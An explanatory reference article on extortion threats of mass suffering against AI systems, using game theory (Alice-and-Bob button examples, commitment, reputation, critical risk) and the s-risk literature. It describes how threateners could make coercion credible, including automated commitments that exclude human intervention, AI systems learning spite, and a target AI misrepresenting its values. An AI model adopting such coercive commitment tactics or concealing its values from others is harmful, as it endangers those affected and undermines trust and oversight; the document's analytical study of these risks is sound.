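# Threats of mass suffering against advanced AI, and whether incomplete values reduce the danger

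## Threats, their targets and suffering risk

A threat of mass suffering against an AI is an attempt to get something from the system by declaring that great suffering will follow if it refuses. The threat can work only on a system whose goals count suffering as bad. The idea comes from a small literature on the worst possible outcomes from advanced AI, which takes its tools from game theory and much of its vocabulary from the philosophy of coercion. Nearly all of this literature is argument rather than observation.

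Suppose an AI system manages power plants, data centres and investments for several million people. Its goals give weight to the welfare of those people and of other minds. A rival company has enough computing power to run digital minds that can suffer. It threatens to create a vast number of them and keep them in agony unless the AI hands over a tenth of what it manages. The company has no other use for these minds, which would use electricity and earn it nothing. Tobias Baumann describes a very similar situation in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. An AI that controls important economic resources might give other AI systems a reason to extort it, and if that AI has learned what people care about, the extorter might threaten whatever would violate those preferences most effectively.

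In this example, the company is the threatener, and the AI is the target, whose decision the threatener wants to change. A threat is a declared intention to do something harmful to another party unless that party gives something up, when the speaker would not otherwise want to do it. What the target gives up to avoid the harm (here, the tenth share) is the concession. If the AI refuses and the company creates the minds, the result is an executed threat. The target need not be the one who suffers. Kidnappers who write to a hostage's family likewise rely on how much the family cares about the hostage.

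Statements about what an AI "cares about" or "prefers" describe its utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected numbers. Suppose the AI's utility function gives 100 to keeping everything with no suffering minds, 90 to losing the tenth share, and −1,000 to keeping everything while the minds suffer. If the company follows through with probability p, refusing has an expected value of 100 − 1,100p, while paying has a value of 90. Paying is therefore better when p exceeds about 0.9%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores how a habit of paying affects the number of future threats, but it shows why a threatener would want to threaten enormous harm, because the target may pay even if it thinks the threat is very probably a bluff.

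A threat is often a bluff, or would be if the threatener could reconsider. Baumann gives an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about their own money. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she demands $1,000 not to press it.

| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
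| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains Alice nothing and costs her $500. If Bob expects her to consider only her payoffs at that point, he has no reason to pay. Alice can change this with a commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action it might not otherwise want to take. For example, she could wire the button to a timer that presses it unless Bob pays. A threat is credible when the target has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out after a refusal, and a commitment is one way to give the target that reason.

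### Warnings, offers and attacks

Most philosophical work on threats goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Scott Anderson's entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces Nozick's account to six conditions. P coerces Q out of doing something if (1) P aims to stop Q from doing it; (2) P makes a claim to Q; (3) the claim is that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than holding back; (4) Q finds the claim credible; (5) Q holds back; and (6) Q does so partly to make the consequence less likely. In the example, P is the company, Q is the AI, and the act is the AI keeping all of its resources.

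On this account, coercion always succeeds, so if Q defies P, P has only attempted to coerce Q. Anderson reports that most philosophers who have taken a position agree with Nozick, though he also points out that whether P succeeds may sometimes depend only on Q's mood that day. Failures matter most to anyone worried about suffering, because a threatener has a threat left to carry out only when the target has refused. That is a good reason to discuss threats, which can fail, rather than coercion.

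A warning has the same "if you do this, that will happen" form as a threat, but the speaker does not arrange the harm to pressure the listener. The company gives a warning if it tells the AI that another firm is about to create suffering minds. It also gives a warning if it says that losing a contract will force it to use a cheaper process that happens to make digital minds suffer, provided that this is true and that it would switch to save money. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about some other source of harm, and wrongful in a different way.

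In everyday English, "threat" can also mean a bare announcement of harm, such as "I'm going to kill you". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Anderson sets such announcements aside because they make no demand. They also do little for the speaker, since warning people of an attack mostly helps them prepare for it. If the company simply created the suffering minds out of hatred for the AI's owners, or broke into the AI's accounts and took the money, that would be plain aggression. In *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener separates physical coercion, which uses force on a person's body, from volitional coercion, which arranges the situation so that the person must act to avoid harm. Unlike a thief who empties the accounts, a threatener needs a decision from the AI, so the AI's goals and its way of making decisions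 affect whether a threat is worth making.

Trade offers are harder to separate from threats, because both have the same logical form. A threatener says a bad thing will happen if and only if the target does some act. A seller says the buyer will go without the goods if and only if the buyer does not pay. Anderson's example is "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

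### The baseline

Anderson distinguishes threats from offers by comparing the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with a baseline, the recipient's situation apart from the proposal. The robber's victim is hurt if she keeps her valuables, whereas normally she could keep them and come to no harm, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who does not pay a travel agent gets no holiday, but he would not have had a free one anyway, so the agent has made an offer. The company's proposal to the AI is a threat by this test, because vast numbers of minds suffer if the AI keeps its resources, and without the demand nobody would have created them. The proposal would still be a threat if the company also promised the AI a useful chip design in return for the tenth share, because refusal would still leave the AI worse off than the baseline.

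This works as long as people agree on the baseline. In Nozick's hard case, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, then one day says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. Kiener describes two baselines that give different answers. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline (what normally happens), because the slave would have been beaten anyway. It is a threat relative to the moral baseline (what ought to happen), because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The slave prefers the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

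Few people would call the owner's proposal a generous offer, but Nozick's repair has not settled how to distinguish threats from offers. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines diverge. Anderson replies that if they always counted, an electricity company that cuts off customers who do not pay would be threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer instead proposed an entirely moral test, under which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he or she ought to be. Even the ordinary course of events is a problematic baseline. A teaching handout, *Coercion* (2026), reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer.

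The slave case has an exact counterpart among AI systems. Suppose the company already runs a billion suffering minds because they do profitable work, and it tells the AI that it will switch to a gentler and more expensive method for a fee. This is a threat by the moral baseline, but an offer when compared with what would have happened without the demand, because the company would have kept running the minds for its own reasons. Baumann leans towards the second baseline in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, where he measures extortion against a "default option", possibly what an agent would have done if it were only maximising its own utility, though he admits that the notion is vague.

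The baseline without the demand is better for estimating risk, but it is a poor guide to blame. Calling the company's proposal an offer means only that the AI's refusal adds no suffering to what was already going on. It does not excuse the company. Threats in this neutral sense are also not always wrong. Kiener mentions the police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". Baumann observes that a law punishing people who fail to help in an emergency technically extorts a pure egoist who would have walked past, and most people are glad to have such laws.

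Suppose the company built its billion suffering minds last year because it expected the AI to pay for their relief. The minds would not exist without the prospect of payment, so the baseline has to be the state of affairs before the company started counting on the money. If the baseline were the morning of the demand, the demand would look like an offer. An outsider may struggle to tell an operation run for profit from one staged for ransom, and the company would have every reason to blur the difference. Baumann, who wants AI systems to respond to threats in a special way, concedes that telling threats from mutually beneficial trade is "quite difficult".

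### Suffering risk

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering far beyond anything that has existed so far. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni uses a definition from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor that refers to suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". The talk *Why s-risks are the worst existential risks* instead uses all the suffering that has occurred on Earth as the threshold, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses all suffering in human history, which is a lower threshold if animals count.

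The threshold for an s-risk is very high, whichever measure one uses. DiGiovanni cites figures of at least 10 billion land animals killed for meat each year since 1970, rising to about 70 billion by 2020. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, holds that even this does not qualify, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. A threat to torment a thousand digital minds would be horrible but not an s-risk. The company's threat becomes one only if the number of minds is astronomical, which is at least conceivable because computers can copy software. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all. If they cannot, carrying out the threat would cause no suffering, though an AI that believed otherwise might still give in.

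Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. Incidental s-risks arise when the most efficient way to achieve a goal causes suffering as a side effect, as in factory farming. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent, for example if wild animals suffer on many planets. Agential s-risks arise when someone causes suffering on purpose. Baumann lists sadism, hatred between groups and revenge among the motives, and adds that parties to an escalating conflict might threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield.

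Threats are grouped with sadism here because both involve deliberate suffering. The company in the example takes no pleasure in pain and would much rather have the money, but it threatens suffering because the AI wants to prevent it. DiGiovanni likewise argues that AI systems in conflict may create terrible outcomes as a tactic, even if none of them wants harm for its own sake. He thinks that deliberately creating suffering is an unlikely goal for any given agent. This is fairly reassuring about sadists but less so about threats, because a threatener needs only an ordinary goal, such as getting richer, and a target that cares. The company's threat would not work on an AI indifferent to suffering. For this reason, some people have asked whether an AI's goals should leave out the worst outcomes, including what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls hyperexistential risks, meaning AI outcomes worse than a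 quick death for everyone.

None of this shows how likely such threats are. Baumann describes his scenarios as informed guesses, with no comparable historical event to check them against.

### Expected harm

In place of an overall probability, it helps to break the danger into parts. Baumann describes extortion as a sequence of moves: the threatener makes a threat or does not, the target gives in or refuses, and the threatener follows through or backs down. Multiplying along the path that ends in suffering gives

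*expected harm = chance that a threat is made × chance that the target refuses it × chance that the threatener then carries it out × harm if carried out*

where each chance assumes that the steps before it have happened. The decomposition is this reference's own. With invented numbers, a 20% chance of a threat, a 50% chance of refusal and a 10% chance of execution multiply to 1%. If execution would mean a billion years of agony added up over all the minds, the expected harm is ten million such years.

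A threat that succeeds contributes nothing to this product. If the AI gives in and the company keeps its word, the AI loses a tenth of its resources and no suffering minds come into existence. Similarly, in the example of Alice and Bob, if Bob pays Alice $1,000, the two still own $20,000 between them, but if he refuses and she presses the button, only $9,500 is left.

An AI should not always give in to threats. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that giving in to a $10,000 demand may cost far more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make threats. Giving in makes refusal rarer but threats more common. A firm policy of refusal may deter threateners who foresee it, but any threats they still make will be refused, and the outcome will then depend on whether they carry them out. Reducing one of these factors can therefore change the others.

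The product also omits some harms. A threatener might carry out part of the threat early to prove it is serious, so that some minds suffer before the AI decides. It might take its tenth share and create the minds anyway. A malicious threatener that gets its share also has more resources for whatever it does next.

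## When a threat of mass suffering against an AI is credible

Without a commitment, Alice has no reason to spend $500 on destroying Bob's $10,000 once he has refused her demand for $1,000. Bob therefore refuses, and Alice, who can foresee this, has nothing to gain from threatening him. Game theorists call this backward induction, which means working out the last decision first, then treating it as fixed when working out the one before it.

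The size of the harm makes no difference to this argument. If the button destroyed ten million dollars of Bob's money, Alice would still lose $500 by pressing it and gain nothing. Likewise, the company would use up resources and gain nothing by carrying out its threat, however many suffering minds it threatened to create. If the company cares only about its own resources and is free to reconsider, and the AI knows this, the threat is not credible.

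### What commitment changes

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a threatener can make a threat believable, even if it would prefer not to carry it out when the time comes, by giving up its freedom to choose. Alice's timer is one way to do this. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, gives the example of a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel. If the other driver doesn't see this, throwing out the wheel only makes a crash more likely.

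Commitment can also be partial. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) counts an actor as committed when it can't back out or would lose significantly by doing so. Suppose Alice gives a friend $600, which the friend keeps if Bob refuses and Alice doesn't press. If Bob refuses, backing down costs her $600 and pressing costs $500, so she presses.

Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that Alice will press is above 1 in 10. If that chance is p, refusing leaves him with $10,000 × (1 − p) on average, while paying leaves him with $9,000. Daniel Ellsberg analysed blackmail this way in "The Theory and Practice of Blackmail", a 1959 lecture that the RAND Corporation published in 1968, and he called this threshold the critical risk. A blackmailer has to raise the victim's estimate above the critical risk, or lower the critical risk by asking for less or threatening a bigger loss.

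Alice also has a threshold for making the threat. If the timer will certainly press the button after a refusal, and she thinks Bob will pay with probability q, she ends up with $11,000 × q + $9,500 × (1 − q) on average. That is more than the $10,000 she has without a threat when q is above 1 in 3. If she is bluffing, she loses nothing in this model when Bob refuses, so she would make the threat whenever there was any chance he would pay. Bob therefore has good reason to ask for evidence beyond her word.

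The thresholds change with the payoffs. Most of the variations below come from Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, and the last comes from his *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

| Version of the example | Bob pays if he puts execution above | A committed Alice gains if she puts payment above |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 33% |
| Alice demands only $10 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 90% | 5% |
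| Pressing costs Alice $5,000 | 10% | 83% |
| Pressing costs Alice $10,000 | 10% | 91% |
| Bob is certain to strike back if she presses, costing Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000 | 9% | 71% |

A tiny demand is very hard to refuse, but Alice would be risking $500 to gain $10. Bob's threat to strike back makes him slightly more willing to pay, since refusing could now cost him $11,000 (the example allows him to go into debt), but it protects him by making Alice much less willing to threaten him in the first place. His counterthreat has the same weakness as her threat, because once his money is gone, punishing her would cost him another $1,000.

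Baumann uses three ratios instead of probabilities. The first is what the threatener can gain divided by what it can lose ($1,000 / $500 = 2). The second is what the target loses by paying divided by the additional amount it would lose if the threat were carried out ($1,000 / $9,000, about 0.11). The third is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener ($10,000 / $500 = 20). He expects extortion to work well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1. The conditions on the first two ratios mean that both thresholds are below 50%. Baumann describes all three conditions as rules of thumb, and a threat that doesn't meet them all can still be worth making if the target is frightened enough.

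The third ratio is less meaningful when the two parties' payoffs aren't measured in the same unit. Doubling every number in a utility function leaves its owner's preferences unchanged, but it would double or halve this ratio. For Alice and Bob, dollars provide a common unit. A company that wants profit and an AI that wants less suffering have no obvious common unit, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the threat to hurt one of them twenty times as much as the other. The thresholds don't have this problem, because each depends on only one party's payoffs.

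Schelling also discussed threats that leave something to chance. Suppose Alice's timer has only a 15% chance of pressing the button after a refusal. This is still above Bob's critical risk, so he should pay. A refusal now costs Alice $75 on average instead of $500, so the threat is worth making if she thinks Bob is more than 7% likely to pay. A threatener who can prove a small chance of carrying out the threat is therefore better off than one who can only prove that they are certain to carry it out.

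### Reputation

Alice may have other people to threaten after Bob. Pressing the button on him costs her $500, but if doing so raises the next victim's chance of paying $1,000 by more than 50 percentage points, she comes out ahead on average. Many people would expect a kidnapping gang or a mafia family to reason like this.

Reinhard Selten's chain-store game (1978) shows that this reasoning is hard to justify. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain can start a ruinous price war or share the market, and sharing earns it more in that town. The reason to fight early is to scare off later rivals, but in the twentieth town there are none left to scare, so the chain will share. Everyone knows this, so a fight in the nineteenth town would achieve nothing either. The same argument applies to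 each earlier town, which means the chain should never fight. Selten accepted the logic but said he would fight if he were running the chain, which is why he called the result a paradox.

Two papers from 1982, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by assuming that each victim sees a small chance that Alice is stubborn and always follows through. The last victim pays if that chance is above 10%. With two victims left, 1% is enough. If the first refused, an ordinary Alice would press the button about 9% of the time to pass for a stubborn one, which, added to the 1% chance that she really is stubborn, makes the first victim's risk 10%. With three victims left, 0.1% is enough. A very slight suspicion can make a long series of threats credible, provided the victims see what happened to one another.

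That last condition is hard for AI agents to meet. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, notes that reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players. It also needs a lasting identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that let AI agents deal with other companies' agents, points out that an agent could otherwise escape its record by returning under a new identity. That would help a cheat shed a bad reputation, but it would make it harder for a threatener to keep a reputation for carrying out threats. Hammond and colleagues favour unique identifiers for agents partly because they think reputation helps cooperation more than coercion. They argue that an agent that wants to be known for carrying out threats at a loss to itself has to accept those losses and then escape punishment.

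Baumann is less sure, because following through may earn a threatener fear and respect but also puts off future trading partners. He expects the effect on the threatener to be bad in most cases, but calls it "far from clear". No one has a record of carrying out threats of mass suffering against an AI, so a threatener would have to build its reputation on smaller threats and hope that the target expected the same behaviour at a vastly larger scale.

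### Threateners who want to do harm

In the backward induction, we assumed that Alice cares only about her own money. Suppose instead that she also values each dollar Bob loses at s dollars. If Bob refuses, pressing costs her $500 and gives her satisfaction worth 10,000 × s dollars, so she will press if s is above 0.05. That much spite makes her threat credible even without a timer or a reputation.

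Spite also creates a problem for Alice. If Bob pays, he still has $9,000, and she will want to destroy that too if s is above about 0.056. Bob then loses everything whether or not he pays, so he may as well keep his $1,000 until the button is pressed. Strong spite makes Alice's threat believable, but it undermines her implied promise that paying will keep Bob safe. *Extortion and trade negotiations* counts a threat as extortion only if carrying it out is worse for the extorter than leaving things as they were. A sufficiently spiteful Alice does not meet this condition and is simply an attacker. For extortion to work, both the threat and the promise need to be believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

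A vengeful Alice doesn't have this problem. If she enjoys hurting people who defied her and has no wish to hurt anyone else, her threat and her promise are both credible. Vengefulness is therefore more useful for extortion than cruelty is. Ellsberg saw a related advantage in seeming unstable. In "The Political Uses of Madness", another of his 1959 lectures, he discussed how Hitler profited from his opponents' belief that he might do things no sensible leader would do. Similarly, Alice's threat can work if Bob thinks there is just a 10% chance that she will lose her temper.

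AI systems might acquire such traits by accident. Hammond and colleagues suggest that training could select for vengefulness, aggression or spite if developers reward systems for doing better than their rivals, because one agent's loss then becomes another's gain. Systems might also pick up vengefulness from human writing. Some willingness to punish is useful because it deters cheating, but the researchers regard vengefulness as a crude way to do this. Their evidence that competition can produce spite comes largely from evolutionary models. They don't report an AI system that accepted a real loss to make another party suffer.

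Some people who make threats already have these traits. In a 2020 report on malevolent actors, David Althaus and Baumann observe that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits played a part in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the report on its *Research* page, along with work from 2023 on making AI systems less likely to be spiteful.

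### The means and the price

To credibly threaten an AI with mass suffering, a third party needs a way to cause that suffering with resources it might conceivably be willing to use. It also has to prove that it would follow through. The target must care about the suffering and have something to give up, and if the victims are digital, it must think they might really suffer. There also can't be a stronger party able to intervene. No one today meets all of these conditions at the scale of a suffering risk.

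States and armed groups can cause great suffering to people, and anyone who controls enough farms can do the same to animals. But a threat of astronomical suffering would probably have to involve digital minds, and no one knows how to build a digital mind that suffers, or whether it can be done.

The price is equally uncertain, but its effect on the threatener's choices is easier to work out. Suppose Alice can choose the size of her button, and pressing it always costs her a twentieth of the damage. If Bob is certain that she will follow through, a button that destroys $1,100 is enough to extract $1,000 from him. Pressing it would cost her only $55, so she would gain from the threat even if she thought him only 6% likely to pay. If Bob thinks she is only 5% likely to follow through, the button has to destroy more than $20,000.

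So enormous threats are most useful to threateners who can't prove much. Baumann notes that a bigger threat is harder to refuse but takes more resources to carry out, and he leaves open what size a threatener would choose. If threateners cared only about profit, those who could better prove their commitment would make more frequent but smaller threats. A target might also believe a bigger threat less because it would take more resources to carry out, and then the threatener would gain less from making the threat bigger.

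### Proof of commitment between AI systems

It is hard to verify that humans will keep a promise to do something pointless and harmful to themselves out of principle. Software's promises might be easier to verify. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni assumes that advanced AI systems may be capable of credible commitments that humans can't make. He builds on program games, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept, and otherwise takes no less than half and fights if they disagree. A threatener could use a much simpler program that runs the harmful process unless payment arrives by noon.

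If the AI could read that program and be sure that nothing else would interfere, it would have its proof. But few interesting agents are a single readable line of code. *Conditional Recall* lists the usual obstacles: the other side may be unable to inspect all of the code, or the owner may change it after the inspection. A commenter on Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* adds that real AI systems will probably be too complicated for anyone to prove much about their behaviour from their source code. This is certainly true of current language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can understand just by reading them.

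The threatener can avoid this difficulty by taking the decision away from the complicated agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* mentions subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Our company might hand control of the data centre to a small program that has short instructions and can't be recalled. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built something similar called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leadership were incapacitated. Moscow didn't announce it, even though a deterrent has to be known to work. Hammond and colleagues use Perimeter to illustrate how dangerous such rigidity can be. They also note that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which gives a threatener a reason to remove people who might change their minds.

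Several recent proposals would make machine commitments easier to check, usually with honest trade in mind. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents the most developed framework. In its running example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract lets the agent spend at most €2,000 and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent runs inside a sealed program called the Airlock. Before booking or sending anything, it must supply a mathematical proof that the limits will still hold, whatever the outside world does in response. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. If the agent proves that it has booked the rooms and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases a €300 fee. Otherwise, the money goes back to the family when the contract expires after 30 days.

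The guarantee holds regardless of the agent's character. An agent that works for a dishonest agency, or that has followed instructions hidden in an email, still can't send the passport anywhere else. Both parties use remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it has loaded, to check what the Airlock is running. They still have to trust the Airlock's code, its proof checker and its description of the outside world, but not each other.

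The central guarantee of such a system is that an agent will stay within limits, which an agent can do by doing nothing. A threatener has to prove that something *will* happen. The automatic refund is closer to what a threatener needs, because it takes place at a deadline whether or not anyone still wants it. Ciliberto and colleagues also discuss penalties that records would trigger automatically, but leave the design of these penalties for later. If the system sent a command to a data centre at the deadline, instead of a refund to a family, it would be a version of Alice's timer. The AI would still have to be satisfied that the command would reach the data centre and that nobody could cut the power.

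Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can make threats more credible, and suggest that some contracts should require extra approval. So far their system consists of theorems and formally checked proofs for one agent under one contract. They have not yet tested whether agents can find the required proofs in time or finish useful work without using too many resources.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that their owner could irrevocably commit to a set of rules for a fixed period. The chips could prove to outsiders that the commitment existed. The proposal is meant for mutual agreements, in which each party binds its chips if the other does the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes another way for agents to make enforceable promises: smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that move money when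 set conditions are met. A threatener could use one to hold the $600 that Alice gave to her friend, but the contract would need a reliable way to detect whether the harm had happened.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that an attestation report shows what software is running and on which device, and argues that this isn't enough to govern an AI agent. Knowing which model is running doesn't tell you what it will do. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that most of the services through which companies currently offer language models lack the hardware needed for attestation. So in October 2026, a threatener could plausibly prove a simple commitment on a simple machine, but a way to prove what a sophisticated AI would decide after a refusal is still conjecture.

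An AI might instead run a copy of the threatener and watch what it does. This requires a faithful copy, and one that doesn't behave differently because it suspects a test. Hammond and colleagues report that simulation can reduce mistrust in theory, but that researchers have yet to study it among real strategic agents. It isn't clear who would benefit either. Baumann considers two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or the target might foresee execution and pay, and he sees no obvious reason to expect one rather than the other. (How a target should choose a policy of refusal is a matter for decision theory.)

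The target also has to receive the proof. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can block itself from learning about the other side's commitments, hoping that the other side then won't bother to make any. He calls this risky because the other side may do the same. Some threats are also harder to prove than others. Baumann points out that a threatener can't show it is serious by carrying out part of a threat early if the threat can only be carried out in the distant future, long after the conflict is over.

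### What the target believes and can give up

An AI that has proof the company is committed to carrying out its threat may still doubt that the minds would suffer. Software that prints "please stop" might not feel anything, and the company could not prove that it does, because there is no accepted test for suffering in software.

A threat may be credible even if the AI doubts that the minds can suffer. With the utilities invented earlier for the AI, giving in was better if the threat was more than about 0.9% likely to be carried out. If the AI thinks execution is 20% likely and gives the minds a 10% chance of being able to suffer, the combined chance is 2%, and it should still give in. Doubt protects the AI only if the combined chance falls below the threshold, and the threatener can lower the threshold by threatening more minds. However, a threatener who only needs to look convincing would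 prefer to run an imitation that takes little compute, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat that way. Threatening humans or animals instead would remove the doubt about suffering, but probably couldn't be done at astronomical scale.

The AI must also care about the victims, and the threatener must know that it does. Baumann suggests that a target might hide or misrepresent its values so that the threatener can't find the most effective threat. This would be hard for a commercial system whose developer publishes the principles it trains the system to follow.

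Finally, the AI needs something that the threatener wants and that it can hand over. Baumann imagines that Bob owns a PhD instead of $10,000, and that Alice has a button that would annul the degree and wipe his memory of it. She would gain nothing by threatening to press it, because he can't transfer a PhD to her. Money and computing power are much easier to transfer, and an AI's knowledge may be too, since others can copy files. Today, companies can limit what an AI can concede. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that agents get explicit human approval before irreversible or high-value transactions. An AI under that rule can't make such a transaction by itself, so the threatener has to persuade a person as well. The rule gives less protection as owners delegate more, and the scenarios in this literature usually assume that they have delegated a great deal.

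### One dominant AI or several

In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann suggests that the most important thing preventing extortion today may be that it is illegal. A private company that threatened to torture digital minds for ransom would have to worry about the police, its electricity supplier and its own employees. States have less to fear from a higher authority, though other states can retaliate.

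If one AI system became far more powerful than everyone else, it would be a tempting target because it would control most of what anyone could want. But a threatener would have to assemble a huge amount of computing power without the AI noticing and shutting it down, so the condition that no stronger party can intervene would usually fail. According to an argument that Baumann reports, a weak threatener can benefit from being easier to predict, since an AI that can read a human perfectly can also see that the human really has made a commitment. This might make the threat credible again, but it wouldn't stop the AI from shutting down the computing power. Threats against a dominant AI would have to come from somewhere out of its reach, or from someone who had hidden the means of carrying them out in advance.

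A threat of mass suffering is more credible in a world with several AI systems of similar strength. Each might have enough computing power to carry out a threat and might be able to check the others' commitments, and none could shut a rival down easily. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems' ability to attack each other's software may improve faster than their ability to defend it, which would make coercion easier and more widespread. Their examples, such as hacking a system to limit its resources, fall well short of mass suffering.

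Targets can also be safer when there are many of them. If most AI systems cared about suffering, a threat to cause it would hurt all those that did, and they might punish the threatener together. Baumann thinks threats would be pointless in a population that never gave in and was quick to punish extortion. This depends largely on whether the targets coordinate. If Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people, she could try to extort them one at a time, and unless the others defended them, she would face no more resistance than from a single target. If she threatened all ten at once, each would be tempted to refuse and let the others pay.

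Several threateners might also pick the same target and compete by making larger threats. The target couldn't satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that competing this way would work, because a target facing many threateners gains little by giving in to one of them.

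## Why threats are carried out although both sides lose

When the timer presses Alice's button, she loses $500 and Bob loses $10,000. Both would have been better off if he had paid her $1,000 or if she had never threatened him. Alice wouldn't have set the timer if she had known that Bob would refuse, and Bob would have paid if he had known that the timer was real. So if both of them know all the facts and reason soundly, either Alice gets her money or she makes no threat, and in neither case is a threat carried out.

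Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, imagines two states bargaining over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both would prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31. The puzzle is why they would fight instead of agreeing on one. Fearon points out that even when a prize is hard to split, such as a throne, rivals could in principle take turns or draw lots, as some Mafia families did to share out construction contracts.

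Both sides' expecting to win doesn't fully explain why they fight. If each state were sure of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 would satisfy them both. But two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't, and they could avoid the war by sharing what they know.

Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders gain while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A threat of mass suffering is partly like that, since the minds that would suffer have no say in the negotiation. But the AI counts their suffering as a loss, so it still has a reason to look for a deal.

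### Hidden information

Suppose Alice's timer will certainly press the button unless Bob pays $1,000, and she correctly thinks he is 80% likely to pay. She gains $1,000 four times in five and loses $500 the other time, for an average gain of $700. The timer presses the button one time in five, which costs the two of them $10,500 together, so the average joint loss is $2,100 per threat. The threat is still a good bet for Alice, and most of the losses fall on Bob.

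One reason Bob might refuse is that he can't inspect the timer. Suppose four Bobs in five think it has slightly more than a 10% chance of being real, so they will pay up to $1,000. The fifth has heard about several fake timers, so he puts the chance at just over 6% and will pay no more than $600. Alice can't tell which Bob she is dealing with. She could demand $600 and be certain to get it, but demanding $1,000 earns her $700 on average. She accepts a one-in-five chance of destroying $10,500 to gain an average of $100 more.

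Todd Sechser (2018), in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, analyses this choice in general. In his model, a state demands part of something that another state owns, and a refusal leads to war. If the first state knows exactly how much the target will bear, it demands exactly that much and the target always gives in. If the target may be either "tough" or "weak", the first state has to choose between a modest demand that both types would accept and a larger one that only the weak type would accept. With Alice's payoffs, the larger demand is better when the chance of facing the tough type is below

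*(larger demand − smaller demand) ÷ (larger demand + cost of carrying out the threat)*

which is $400 / $1,500, or about 27%.

In Sechser's model, stronger states demand more, so their threats may fail as often as those of weaker states, or more often. In the dollar example, if Bob had $100,000 and the button destroyed all of it, the two demands would be $10,000 and $6,000. If pressing still cost Alice $500, she would choose the larger demand unless Bob was more than 38% likely to refuse it. Similarly, a company that could threaten more suffering might accept a higher risk of having to cause it. Sechser also finds that threats succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because threateners ask them for less. His model doesn't let the target make a counteroffer, and he describes it as a first look at the problem.

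Stalin faced this choice in 1939, when he demanded bases and territory from Finland without knowing how hard the Finns would fight. His negotiators pointed at a map and kept asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. According to Sechser, the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland gave up more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

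The company that threatens the AI would have to guess just as much. It may not know how much weight the AI gives to digital minds, how likely the AI thinks it is that they can suffer, or whether the developers have bound it to refuse. The AI may not know how much the computing would cost the company, whether the company's commitment has a loophole, or whom else the company is afraid of. Fear of a third party can restrain the side making threats. *The Power to Hurt*, a 2003 article on coercion in war, recounts that the American government kept irrigation works off its list of bombing targets in Vietnam because President Johnson feared drawing China into the war.

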